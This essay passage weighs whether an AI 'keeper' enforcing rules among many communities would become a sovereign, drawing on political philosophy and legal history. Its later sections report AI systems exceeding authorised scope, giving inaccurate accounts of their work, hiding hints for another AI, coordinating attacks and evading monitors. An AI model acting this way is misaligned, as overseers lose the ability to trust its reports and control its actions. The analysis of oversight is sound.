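Suppose an embargo on Arden costs each participant $1 billion and prevents a war that would cost each of the ninety-nine other communities $5 billion. It works if at least eighty join. Everyone gains if it succeeds, but a community that expects eighty others to join can save its $1 billion and still avoid the war. If twenty communities reason like this, only seventy-nine join and the embargo fails.

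Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines a similar problem in a different setting, namely how people could pay for things that many value for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. It considers contracts that take effect only if enough people sign. If a contract requires everyone to sign, one stubborn or mistaken person can block it. If it requires 90 percent, each person has a reason to sign only if their signature is likely to make the difference. Forethought's models suggest that such contracts usually fail in populations of thousands to tens of millions unless the gains are enormous.

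The hundred communities are in a better position because there are far fewer of them and they will meet again after this embargo. Forethought says it has spent less time on schemes with repeated rounds, and that some such scheme may work. The communities can also exclude shirkers from their defence pact, whereas nobody can stop a person from being glad that factory farming has ended. But exclusion is itself a sanction that burdens the communities imposing it. If the shirker controls the only mountain pass into Brook, the others may protect it whether it contributes or not.

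Forethought's larger argument supports one half of the case against a single keeper and undermines the other. In one thought experiment, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations that everyone values, but each cares a thousand times more about their own simulations. Acting separately, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to create the civilisations instead, each gets a million times as much of the shared good as they could create alone, and ends up a thousand times better off by their own standards. The gains grow with the number of people who have resources to trade, which is a reason to spread power widely.

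But each of the million would most like to keep their own simulations while everyone else switches. Forethought therefore argues against highly fragmented governance, such as a world of millions of independent polities that nobody can compel to contribute. It prefers governments that can tax, and would accept a few of them instead of one. It is unsure how widely the argument applies. If people spend a fixed share of their money on shared goods whatever the price, coordination changes nothing, and with some other preferences, spreading resources out reduces spending on shared goods. Still, if Forethought is right, communities that reject a single keeper should at least form a few large federations with the power to tax.

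### A coalition that becomes the keeper

A permanent league is the obvious cure for free-riding, but it can become a sovereign over communities that never agreed to it. Suppose sixty of a hundred communities create a common treasury and a joint army, and fine any member that skips an embargo. The league keeps the peace well, so it gets more money and duties, until the other forty can neither overrule nor resist it. Its rules may also be thicker than an AI keeper's, because the sixty can write their own first-order values into them.

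AI could speed this up. Another commenter on Tang's talk argued that separate AIs could agree to combine their goals and in effect become one agent, leaving out humans, who would have less to offer. The Foresight Institute worries that AIs able to check each other's code could make binding commitments that humans can't match. The tools that make an embargo credible could therefore also help AIs form a cartel, and they might do so secretly. In an experiment the Institute describes, De Witt and colleagues gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to disclose the news, though it was free to discuss the weather. When asked for investment advice, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon, and another AI understood the hint.

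Tang's limits on stewards could apply to a league too. The league's mandate could expire every few years, and its members could keep their own troops and AI systems. Members could then leave a league that turned oppressive, which nobody can do with an unbeatable AI. But the league would be weakest when its mandate was about to run out. An enemy could wait for that date, and the members would be tempted to abolish the expiry date.

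### A community stronger than the rest

Mutual enforcement depends on no community being too strong for the others. If Arden has 40 percent of the world's military strength, communities with more than two-thirds of the remaining strength must fight together to outmatch it. If Arden has more than 50 percent, the others can't outmatch it even if they all unite. The Foresight Institute concedes that the expectation of voluntary dealing can collapse once one entity is nearly as large as the rest of the world.

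One community could become as strong as all the others combined without attacking anyone. If all hundred communities started out equal, but Arden doubled its strength every year while the others took two years, Arden would match the other ninety-nine combined in a little over thirteen years. A community that let its AI improve itself with few restrictions might grow like this while its more cautious neighbours fell behind. A commenter on Tang's talk made a similar point, comparing unbounded AIs to the ambitious people who tend to have the most influence on the world. Tang accepted this for a world in which attack is easier than defence, and proposed developing technology that makes defence easier. With good enough defences, a small community could hold out against a much larger one. But if a cheap new weapon favours the attacker, Arden could win well before it had half of the total strength.

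The other communities would therefore have to restrain Arden while it was still weak and had done no harm. They could cap the computing power any community may own and enforce the cap with inspections. Some communities have no wish to grow and would readily accept this. But if the people of Arden believe intelligence ought to spread through the universe, the cap would stop them from pursuing what they care about most, and they would have good reason to say their neighbours had taken sides.

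## The case for a keeper with a substantive moral code

The cap on Arden's computing power and UniGov's lessons suggest that a keeper can't avoid taking sides. If so, it could take sides openly by enforcing some first-order values inside every community, such as "nobody may marry off a child", even where most residents disagree. Everyone could read and dispute this moral code, whereas a keeper that claims to be neutral can hide the same choices in its definition of "harm" or "member".

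Philosophers had a version of this argument in the 1990s about religious and ethnic minorities in liberal democracies. They worried about "minorities within minorities", such as women, children, dissenters and gay people, who have little power within a group that already has little power in society. A state that protects such a group from outsiders may also protect its leaders from challenges by their own members.

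### Kymlicka's limits on group rights

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka defends special rights for minority cultures because he thinks people need a range of options to choose how to live, and their own culture supplies those options and gives them meaning. Members of the majority already have this support, since schools and offices use their language. Members of a minority may lose it through no choice of their own, so he thinks the state owes them help. Since these rights exist to let people choose how to live, a group can't use them to stop its own members from choosing.

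According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), Kymlicka accepts "external protections", which a group claims against outsiders, and rejects "internal restrictions", which it claims against its own members. Quebec's limits on the use of English protect French speakers from the larger society around them. A Pueblo rule that denies membership to the children of women who marry outsiders restricts the group's own women.

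A keeper that followed Kymlicka might stop rich neighbours from buying up a small community's land, but it wouldn't help the community's elders silence a critic. It is less clear that it would intervene to free the critic. Kymlicka later exempted national minorities, such as conquered indigenous peoples, from the demand that they follow liberal principles internally. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin found this exception unconvincing in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998). The hundred communities govern their own land, which makes them more like national minorities than immigrant neighbourhoods, so Kymlicka's theory may justify less interference than supporters of a moral code want.

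### Okin on who is able to leave

Okin also thought that Kymlicka overlooked oppression within the family. He would refuse special rights to a group that kept women from voting or going to school, but men control women mostly at home, where there may be no written rule to object to. Religious and cultural groups most want to control their own laws on marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance, so letting them do so affects women far more than men. If Kymlicka applied his test to family life, Okin says, almost no culture would pass.

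Outsiders seldom see what happens inside a community. In December 1996 an immigrant from rural Iraq asked the police in a Midwestern American town to find his missing daughter. He explained that he had arranged for a cleric to marry her and her sister, aged thirteen and fourteen, to two of his friends in their late twenties. The police arrested him and both husbands, but they would probably never have heard of the marriages if he hadn't told them.

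The exit right is weakest for the people who most need it, because the same practices that make a girl want to leave also take away her means of leaving. In many of the immigrant families Okin describes, daughters, unlike their brothers, do housework that interferes with their schoolwork. Parents often take daughters out of school to marry, so the girls lose the earning power that would let them live alone or bargain with a husband. A girl who resists may expect her family to disown her or send her abroad. Her brother has less reason to leave and is better able to. Laurie Olsen, who studied immigrants at a California high school, found that the boys tended to feel free to choose between two cultures, while the girls felt they had to navigate between them at considerable personal sacrifice.

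The girl also has to want to leave. If people have treated her as inferior since birth, she may not think she deserves anything better, so her staying doesn't show that she is content. Older women can't be relied on to speak for her either. Okin explains in *Susan Okin Responds* that it is hard to question rules that have shaped one's whole life, and that an older woman's standing depends partly on having raised her children to follow them.

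UniGov's free flight covers the journey and little else. Okin's later article *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) is about "realistic" rights of exit, and to provide one, a keeper would have to do much more. It might require schooling for girls, set a minimum age for marriage and give every leaver somewhere to live. With these additions, the rule that anyone may leave becomes a small moral code. The minimum age would bind a community that thinks girls should marry at fourteen, even if a defender of few rules called each addition a condition of exit and denied that it judges family life.

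Okin wanted liberal states to do more than make it possible for members to leave such groups. She wanted states to teach the groups that they would not tolerate practices that violate members' rights, and to punish people where teaching failed.

### Kukathas on why toleration should win

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2001), in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism conflict, but he sides with multiculturalism. He argues that people disagree fundamentally about ethics, so a good society tolerates their differences and doesn't let the powerful settle them by force. Such a society gives groups no subsidies or special rights. A group has authority over its members only while they go along with it, and they are always free to leave.

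According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kukathas accepts in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that the state would tolerate communities that leave children illiterate, enforce arranged marriages, deny children conventional medical care and inflict cruel punishments. This is harsher than Scott Alexander's archipelago, where UniGov at least inspects how parents raise their children.

Kukathas doesn't deny that men will usually dominate women in many of these groups, or that families will bully their daughters into marriage, but he objects to the remedy. Correcting the balance of power inside a group requires creating a greater power above it, and the people who have captured the group are better placed than its weaker members to capture that power too. Elites from different groups may also have more in common with each other than with the people below them.

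He also doubts that force can remedy subtler kinds of pressure. A court can annul a forced marriage when the bride appeals, and Kukathas thinks it should. But another bride may dread her marriage and go through with it because she believes it is her duty. Punishment will not change that belief, and an official who dismisses her decision as conditioning denies her a say in another way.

Kukathas's example of reform from above is Australia, where governments took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes. Most of the officials meant well, believing the children would escape stigma and get a better education. But the policy traumatised both the children and their parents, and it began to end only in the 1970s. This is strong evidence that good intentions don't make an enforcer safe, but weaker evidence against a moral code, because a rule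 against taking children from their parents without proof of abuse would have stopped the policy. Kukathas could answer that the same officials would have written the rule.

His own position needs more of a code than it seems to. He says that culture never excuses a crime or a broken contract. That gives people some protection in a country with a criminal law, but the hundred communities share no such law. Either the keeper writes one, and has to decide whether wife-beating is a crime, or each community decides for itself and a beaten wife has only the right to leave. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, notes that this right depends on the society a person would enter as well as the group she leaves and her position in it. A runaway in California is already surrounded by another society, but one who leaves a community under the keeper needs one of the other ninety-nine to take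 her in.

Enforcement can make leaving harder, too. France banned religious dress in state schools. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Cécile Laborde argues that such bans encourage Muslim parents to send their daughters to religious schools, where the girls meet fewer other worldviews. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, thinks the choice between exit and intervention is too narrow because scholars have overlooked the state's own part in the problem. Okin herself recommended giving young women full representation whenever a group negotiates for rights. A keeper could ask for that before signing an agreement with a community, and it might learn more that way than by inspecting homes.

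### Human rights as a fixed limit

*Infrastructuring Contestability* (Mayer, 2025) proposes that AI systems combine community values with a fixed moral code. Communities would write "value profiles" that software can read, and each user would decide which profiles guide an AI at any moment. The same person might use a scientific community's profile for a news feed and a family-friendly one for a group chat. Members who dislike their community's profile could split off and start another with different values.

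All of this happens within what Mayer calls non-negotiable meta-rules. They come from universal human rights, existing laws such as those on data protection and hate speech, and widely accepted norms, including the prevention of direct harm, the protection of minors and ecological sustainability. Mayer justifies these limits with the philosopher Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance, the idea that unlimited tolerance lets the intolerant destroy tolerance.

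Several of these "meta-rules" are first-order values. A ban on inciting violence against another group can count as a rule about how groups deal with one another, but a requirement of ecological sustainability governs how a community treats its own forest, even if no neighbour would notice the loss. Existing law doesn't offer common ground either, since Germany punishes Holocaust denial and the United States Constitution generally protects it.

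Mayer wants broad democratic processes to make the rules legitimate. It is hard to see how the rules can then be non-negotiable, because a later vote could change them. A majority of the hundred communities could also write its own morality into the code, as the league of sixty could. Mayer admits that establishing and enforcing the rules is a political problem, and illustrates the scheme with scenarios but leaves empirical studies for later. The scheme also suits software better than towns, because a child can't switch parents the way a user can instantly switch profiles.

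### Ramsahoye's conditions for intervention

Ramsahoye favours a world of many separate cultures but would not leave all of them alone. Voluntary cooperation is the default, but only for communities that uphold minimum liberal standards, above all the freedom to leave and to enter. If a regime invokes the principle of non-interference to trap its members and suppress their rights, outsiders may have to dismantle it through "non-violent, strategically targeted interventions".

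Okin would ask for more, since these conditions would still let a community treat its daughters as inferior as long as they were free to leave. But even these conditions are demanding. Ramsahoye doesn't explain how outsiders could dismantle a regime with walls and armed guards without violence. Freedom of entry would also cause problems for harmless communities, such as a convent, which couldn't remain one for long if it had to admit everybody. And the conditions wouldn't rule out a regime that designed its members never to want to leave, which Ramsahoye expects AI to make possible.

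Cultures that try to spread everywhere would face harsher treatment. Ramsahoye wants the system to contain them, so that they can compete for influence but can't violate another community's sovereignty. If AI makes ideas easier to spread than to resist, containment will fail, and Ramsahoye then considers excluding such cultures or even eliminating them. Nozick's framework allowed missionaries, but under Ramsahoye's rule a keeper might have to act against a religion because it was too effective at converting people.

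Ramsahoye goes this far because a diverse world can go wrong by shutting out good cultures or by keeping bad ones. If nobody may interfere with anybody, cruel communities could last as long as kind ones, perhaps forever. In the article's example, contact with outsiders ended a moral catastrophe when the British East India Company banned sati, the burning of Hindu widows. Few people today would want a keeper to have protected the custom, even though the Company was a conqueror with no right to be there.

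### The symmetry problem

In Ramsahoye's article, Aggarwal develops his warning about closed borders into a dilemma for anyone who wants to protect both cultures and their members. A small religious town, for example, might receive thousands of messages a day from AI recruiters working for a larger culture, each tailored to one resident's weaknesses. To survive, the town might filter its network and post guards at the gate to turn strangers away. But the filter would also keep a teenager from learning that anyone shares her doubts, and the guards could stop her from leaving.

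If the keeper orders the town to take down its barriers, residents will be exposed to the recruiters as well as the facts. Aggarwal calls this the symmetry problem. Measures that protect communities from takeover by a single culture also push them towards locking their members in, while measures that open them up make a takeover easier. Removing the keeper wouldn't help, because communities would put up the same barriers on their own as those without barriers lost members.

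The only way out would be a selective defence that blocks hostile influence and lets honest information through. Aggarwal treats whether such a defence is possible as an open empirical question, but it is also partly a moral one. Engineers may learn to detect a forged video, but a sermon that makes a child afraid of hell is manipulation to an atheist and a truthful warning to a believer. A keeper that blocked the video but not the sermon would be taking sides. It could mostly avoid this by guaranteeing a few things that no barrier may block, such as a list of other communities and a way to call for help. The town could then keep out the recruiters, and the teenager would at least know whom to ask for help.

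### What governments have agreed to

Governments have already tried to write a moral code for the whole world. On 10 December 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The abstainers were six communist states, South Africa, which was introducing apartheid, and Saudi Arabia, which objected to the passages on marriage and the freedom to change religion.

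No country voted against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is impressive for a text that covers family life, work and belief. But most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule and had no vote. The Declaration also wasn't legally binding, so a government could support it without expecting anyone to enforce it. A community that voted for the keeper's code would have to expect the keeper to enforce it.

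The convention on discrimination against women, which the General Assembly adopted in 1979, is a better test because it binds the states that join. Nearly every state has joined, though the United States has signed it without ratifying. But dozens joined with reservations, which are formal refusals to accept certain parts. Saudi Arabia declared that it need not observe any term that contradicts Islamic law. Many other reservations concern Article 16, which requires equality in marriage and the family. Okin said these are the matters that religious and cultural groups most want to control, so agreement is weakest where she thought women most needed protection.

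The convention forbids reservations that defeat its purpose, and several European governments have objected to some on that ground, but the states that made them are still members. Morocco withdrew its reservation to Article 16 in 2011, and Tunisia did the same in 2014. They could join first and reform later because they didn't have to accept the article at the start. A keeper that allowed reservations would give communities the same option, but wives and daughters would be unprotected in the meantime. If it allowed none, many communities would never sign.

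### One culture's code for everyone

Critics say a substantive code makes one culture's values universal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh argues that liberal theory can't be an impartial framework for relations between cultures, because liberalism is a culture too. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, accuses Okin of using criminal cases such as kidnapping and wife-murder to portray whole migrant cultures as uniform.

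An outsider may also misread a community's practices. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. He calls it impractical and dangerous to make minorities reform their own practices before they get any rights, because beyond a certain point nobody can measure inequality between the sexes. An AI keeper that counted headscarves as evidence of oppression would misread such choices in every community at once.

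Okin replies that it is usually the men in charge who say "this is our culture." The 1995 United Nations conference on women in Beijing declared in its final document that states must protect human rights whatever their political, economic and cultural systems, and called for an end to traditional practices that violate women's rights. Okin saw in the document the views of thousands of activists from poorer countries. Kukathas rejects her conclusion but defends her against the charge of cultural imperialism, because many non-Western women make the same complaints about their own traditions. Sati also had critics at home, including the Bengali reformer Ram Mohan Roy, who campaigned against it before the British banned it in 1829.

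This reply shows that such a code needn't be foreign to a community, but a member's dissent can't be enough to justify enforcing it. If a farmer's vegan daughter objected to the slaughterhouse, a keeper that closed it for her sake would still be making a thick ruling. A girl who refuses a forced marriage has a stronger claim because she is the one being married. A keeper could therefore limit its code to practices imposed on people who reject them. That would cover the marriages that Kukathas would annul and many of the cases that troubled Okin.

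A rule based on consent and the right to leave wouldn't cover an infant who needs a blood transfusion that her parents' religion forbids. She can't accept or reject the practice, and without the transfusion she will die before she is old enough to leave. Unless a purely procedural rule can settle such cases, the keeper has to decide whether her life matters more than what her parents believe about her soul.

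## Whether the enforcer becomes the ruler

If a keeper orders the blood transfusion, the infant's parents have nobody to appeal to. A keeper with a long moral code makes many such decisions, but a keeper with a single thin rule, such as "no army may cross a border", could also become a sovereign just by enforcing that rule properly, without aiming to rule anyone.

### From one rule to the last word

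A keeper slightly stronger than Arden can stop Arden if it invades Brook alone, but Arden could then look for allies. To guarantee the rule, the keeper has to be stronger than any possible coalition, even one of ninety-nine communities against a single other. Once it is that strong, the communities have to obey the rule even if they come to hate it.

The keeper then has to decide what the rule means. Suppose Arden sends forty thousand unarmed settlers into Brook, or a computer virus that shuts down Brook's hospitals. The people who wrote the rule were thinking of tanks. Anyone can judge whether settlers or a virus count as an army, but only the keeper can enforce its judgment against everyone else's wishes. The English bishop Benjamin Hoadly told George I in a 1717 sermon that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the real lawgiver, not the person who first wrote them.

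The keeper also decides which disputes it handles. When Brook's fishing boats follow the cod into Arden's waters with armed guards on board, Arden calls it an invasion, but Brook says its boats are only fishing. If the keeper replies that it doesn't deal with fishing, Brook wins the dispute because its boats stay in Arden's waters.

German lawyers call the authority to set the limits of one's own authority *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. Germany's constitutional court and the European Union's highest court both claim it. In 2020 the German court declared that the EU court had exceeded its powers by approving a bond-buying programme of the European Central Bank. Neither court could force the other to give way, and the dispute eased after the bank supplied documents explaining its decision. The hundred communities couldn't resist in this way against a keeper that was stronger than all of them.

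The keeper needs electricity, computer chips and a way to replace damaged machines. If it depended on donations, a rich community could get a favourable ruling by threatening to stop giving, so an impartial keeper needs an income that nobody can cut off. It also has to watch borders to stop armies, and computer networks once it has ruled that a computer virus counts as an army. Searching those networks for viruses will also reveal a good deal else, such as which elder takes bribes and who is planning to leave.

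The communities might reserve the right to dismiss the keeper by a vote, but a keeper that can defeat any coalition can ignore the vote. They could then dismiss it only if it agreed to go, which would make it a sovereign even though it still enforced only one rule.

### Power held and power used

An AI with the power to enforce the rules between communities might rarely act, but it would still be a sovereign, because sovereignty depends on the power a body holds. How much of that power it uses only affects how much people notice its rule.

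The British monarch can legally refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since 1708. If one did, Parliament could take the power away, so the monarch isn't sovereign. A keeper that had given no orders for three hundred years would look just as harmless, but it would be sovereign because nobody could take its power away.

Unused power also changes how people behave. A community that wants to build rockets to explore space may drop the plan because the keeper might mistake them for missiles. A list of the keeper's rulings would not show this influence, because the keeper did nothing.

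Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It has these abilities whether or not it uses them. Bostrom still counts it as a singleton if the agency is a superintelligent machine that enforces only a few background conditions, such as security, and the inhabitants of its domain almost never notice it.

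His category is much broader than world government. A moral code could become a singleton if its followers favored one another enough to give everyone else a reason to adopt it too. The hundred communities could therefore create a singleton without building a keeper if they enforced a strict enough code on one another.

Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would have the habits of a large bureaucracy, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand its own powers. He sees good reasons to want one, including an end to arms races, and thinks one is more likely than not to form eventually. His main worry is that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it or intervene, and its reformers can copy better-run neighbours. None of these checks would apply to a singleton, and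 surveillance might make it permanent. Communities under a keeper could still learn from one another's mistakes, but they would find it harder to learn from the keeper's because they would have no second keeper to compare it with.

### How a protection agency turns into a state

Nozick described how a sovereign could arise without anyone deciding to create one. He was answering individualist anarchists such as the economist Murray Rothbard, who argued that every state violates rights by taxing people and suppressing its competitors. Nozick tried to show that a minimal state could emerge without violating anyone's rights.

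Nozick starts with people who have rights but no government. They hire private agencies to catch thieves and settle disputes. When clients of two agencies quarrel, the agencies could fight, but fighting is expensive and customers prefer an agency that settles things peacefully. The agencies therefore agree on procedures and courts of appeal, which leaves any agency outside the network at a huge disadvantage. Protection also becomes more valuable as an agency grows, because it can settle a quarrel between two of its own clients more easily than one with an outsider. Clients move to the largest network, which makes it more attractive to others, until one network, which he calls the dominant protective association, covers most of the territory.

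A few people still enforce their own rights, and one of them might convict suspected thieves by tossing a coin. The association wants to protect its clients from such trials, and by now only it is strong enough to forbid them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Nozick lets the association suppress outlaws outright, but it must leave people alone if their methods are about as reliable as its own. It may also stop people whose methods are moderately risky if it compensates them. The association then has something close to a monopoly on force, so Nozick counts it as a state, even though its customers only wanted better protection.

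The encyclopedia points out two weak steps in Nozick's argument. He treats a network of separate agencies as one unified system, although its members might still compete and so fall short of being a state. He also lets the association override people's rights if it compensates them, while elsewhere he insists that nobody may use a person without their consent. A further problem for the hundred communities is that the association itself decides whose methods are too risky.

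AI defence could develop in a similar way. Suppose ten companies sell AI systems that guard borders, and systems from the same company share what their sensors detect. Communities would switch to the largest company because its systems would detect the most. After some years, its AI might protect ninety out of a hundred communities, and the other ten couldn't safely refuse its terms. According to the encyclopedia, Nozick's minimal state doesn't tax anyone or force anyone to subscribe. But customers could restrain the agencies at the start only because they could switch to a competitor, and by the end they no longer have that option. Opponents of a single keeper would therefore have to stop one from growing, as well as refuse to build one.

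### Why a ruler's promise is hard to believe

A keeper could promise never to use its strength beyond its one rule, but nobody could hold it to that promise. Krier acknowledged the same problem, which Acemoglu discusses in relation to the political Coase theorem. The theorem, as *The Political Coase Theorem* states it, is that people who can bargain at no cost should agree on efficient policies however they divide power. Without enforceable promises, they may fail to reach even a bargain that would benefit both sides.

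Suppose Brook could spend $5 billion on a power station that would produce $10 billion worth of electricity. The keeper promises to take only $1 billion in tax, which would leave Brook with a profit of $4 billion. But once Brook has built the station, the keeper could take $8 billion, and Brook would have lost $3 billion. If Brook expects this, it won't build, and the keeper won't get even its $1 billion. Both would be better off if the keeper could make its promise binding.

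Kings had the same trouble with lenders. In 1672 Charles II of England stopped repaying the London bankers who had lent him money, and they couldn't make him. After the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament firmer control over taxes and spending, English governments could borrow far more, and eventually at lower interest. Lenders trusted the crown more because the king had less power. *The Political Coase Theorem* found in a laboratory test that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if doing so meant redistributing political power. This result agrees with the English case, though a laboratory game is a weak guide to a sovereign AI.

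The danger of war is greatest while the keeper is still getting stronger. For example, the communities might have an even chance of winning a war now but no chance in ten years. The war would destroy a fifth of what they own, and if they lost, they would lose the rest, so on average they would keep 40 percent. They have a reason to attack now if they expect the keeper to leave them less than that later. The keeper could offer to leave them 90 percent, which might suit both sides better than a war, but after ten years nothing would force it to honor the offer.

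An AI might solve this problem where Charles II couldn't. His bankers couldn't inspect his intentions, but engineers may one day be able to inspect an AI's goals and confirm that it wants only to follow its rule. The communities could then believe its promise without having anyone to enforce it. They would need a reliable way to read the AI's goals and would need to know that nobody, including the AI, could change those goals afterwards.

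### From interstate trade to a farmer's own wheat

The rule a keeper enforces might grow even if the keeper means to stay within it. The United States Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, including the power to regulate commerce "among the several States", and reserves the rest to the states or the people. The commerce power works roughly like a spillover clause, since each state governs what happens within its borders and Congress governs trade that crosses them. In 1895 the Supreme Court read this power so narrowly that it didn't cover a company refining nearly all the country's sugar, because the Court considered refining to be manufacturing, not commerce.

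By 1942 the Supreme Court had changed its reading of the Commerce Clause. To raise the price of wheat, Congress had limited how much each farm could grow. Roscoe Filburn, a farmer in Ohio, was allowed to plant 11.1 acres but planted 23. He said the extra wheat was for his own farm, to use as animal feed, flour and seed. The government charged him a penalty of $117.11. In *Wickard v. Filburn*, the Court unanimously sided with the government. It reasoned that a farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't buy any, and that although Filburn's effect on the market was trivial, thousands of farmers doing the same would lower the price. Congress could therefore regulate wheat that never left the farm where it grew.

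The economics is sound, which makes the argument hard to limit. Almost anything affects trade if enough people do it. A keeper with a rule against harmful spillovers could use the same reasoning to regulate one family's stove, because smoke from a million stoves harms people across the border even though smoke from one does not.

Congress also used its power over trade to settle a moral question. Ollie's Barbecue, a restaurant in Birmingham, Alabama, refused to serve black customers in its dining room. In 1964 the Court let Congress forbid this, partly because 46 percent of the money the restaurant spent on food went to meat from outside the state. Few people now regret the result. But the wrong done to the customers had nothing to do with where the meat came from, so a clause about trade had become a way to make a thick ruling.

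The Court finally set a limit in *United States v. Lopez* (1995). Alfonso Lopez, a high-school student in San Antonio, had taken a handgun to school, breaking a federal law against guns near schools. The government argued that violent crime raises insurance costs and that frightened pupils grow up to be less productive workers. The Court rejected this reasoning by five votes to four, saying it would leave hardly anything that Congress couldn't regulate. The Court had not struck down a law for exceeding the commerce power in nearly sixty years.

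The limit was modest. The Court left *Wickard* in place, and Congress soon passed the gun law again, restricting it to guns that had moved in or affected interstate commerce, which covers nearly all guns. In 2005 the Court relied on *Wickard* to let Congress ban marijuana that patients in California grew at home for their own use.

The blogger unifixion, in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, blames Franklin Roosevelt for using the Depression as a pretext to trample on the limits of federal power. The crisis mattered, but the courts were still reasoning the same way in 1964 and 2005, long after it ended. Congress is an imperfect comparison for an AI keeper, because voters elected its members and often wanted these laws. A keeper would face less of that pressure. But a keeper that interpreted its own rule would have no separate court to stop it, as the Supreme Court stopped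 Congress in *Lopez*.

### Whether AI systems stay within an assigned scope

Present AI systems don't reliably keep to the scope people give them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also become less likely to leave work unfinished, and according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI finds it difficult to make a model persistent while keeping it within bounds. Newer models aren't consistently better or worse. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more inclined than GPT-5.5 to exceed the user's intent, then found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within scope. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps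 GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks through other people's software in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra may have suspected a simulation. Still, it sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after resuming training with its models cut off from the internet. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), when the new model reports on its work, it more often leaves out obstacles it met than GPT-6 Astra does. OpenAI has also trained a model specifically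 to attack only the targets that a security researcher has authorised, which Riley, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, links to a break-in by OpenAI's agents that July. None of these systems is a keeper, and a better method may come along, but nobody could safely give one of them an army and rely on its instructions alone to keep it within scope.

### Narrow mandates and divided keepers

The simplest limit on an enforcer is a short written mandate. Unifixion argues that the more urgent a shared problem is, the narrower the mandate of the body that handles it should be. Its example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't turning nuclear material into weapons. If activists used the agency to promote women's rights in Iran, Unifixion predicts that the agency would lose its credibility and Iran would end up with a bomb and no progress on women's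 rights.

This is a good argument about the agency, which has to respect its mandate because governments can expel its inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002 and 2009. A keeper that nobody can expel doesn't depend on its credibility in this way.

The wording of the mandate can still help limit the keeper's power. "No armed vehicle may cross a border" forbids a specific act, whereas "no community may harm another" forbids anything with a harmful effect, and *Wickard* shows how far a power over effects can reach. A list of forbidden acts would miss the virus in Brook's hospitals, but the communities could add viruses to the list themselves, so the keeper wouldn't have to stretch the word "army" to cover them.

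They could also divide the job among several keepers. Suppose three AIs judge every case and act only if two agree. If each is wrong in one case out of a hundred, and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong in about three cases out of ten thousand. But if all three are copies of one model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and most of this benefit disappears.

The AIs might also work together when they shouldn't. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that hundreds of agents coordinated in the attack and that OpenAI should have contained them. No court has tested these allegations. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents' actions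 were an unintended result of their attempts to solve a cybersecurity test. So agents can coordinate against outsiders even if nobody designed them to.

The job could also be divided by function, with a court of people from many communities interpreting the rules and an AI enforcing the court's decisions. The US Supreme Court has no army either, and presidents usually obey it, partly because a president who defied it would need the help of officials and soldiers, many of whom might refuse. An AI that controls its own machines could defy the court without anyone's help. The court would have more power if people had to authorise each use of force, but the AI would then be slower to respond to an attack.

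### Audits, vetoes and expiry dates

Outside auditors could check whether the keeper follows its rules. OpenAI began something similar in November 2026, when it agreed to let four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its systems from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what they are evaluating. But Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

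Audits can also miss problems or find them late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two incidents "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months later. A capable system may behave differently when it detects a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes the safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which records more signs than before that the model detects tests. In some trials, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

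Even a perfect audit only produces information. If auditors find that OpenAI has broken its commitments, California can sue it and customers can leave. A sovereign keeper could continue breaking its commitments even after auditors published the same finding.

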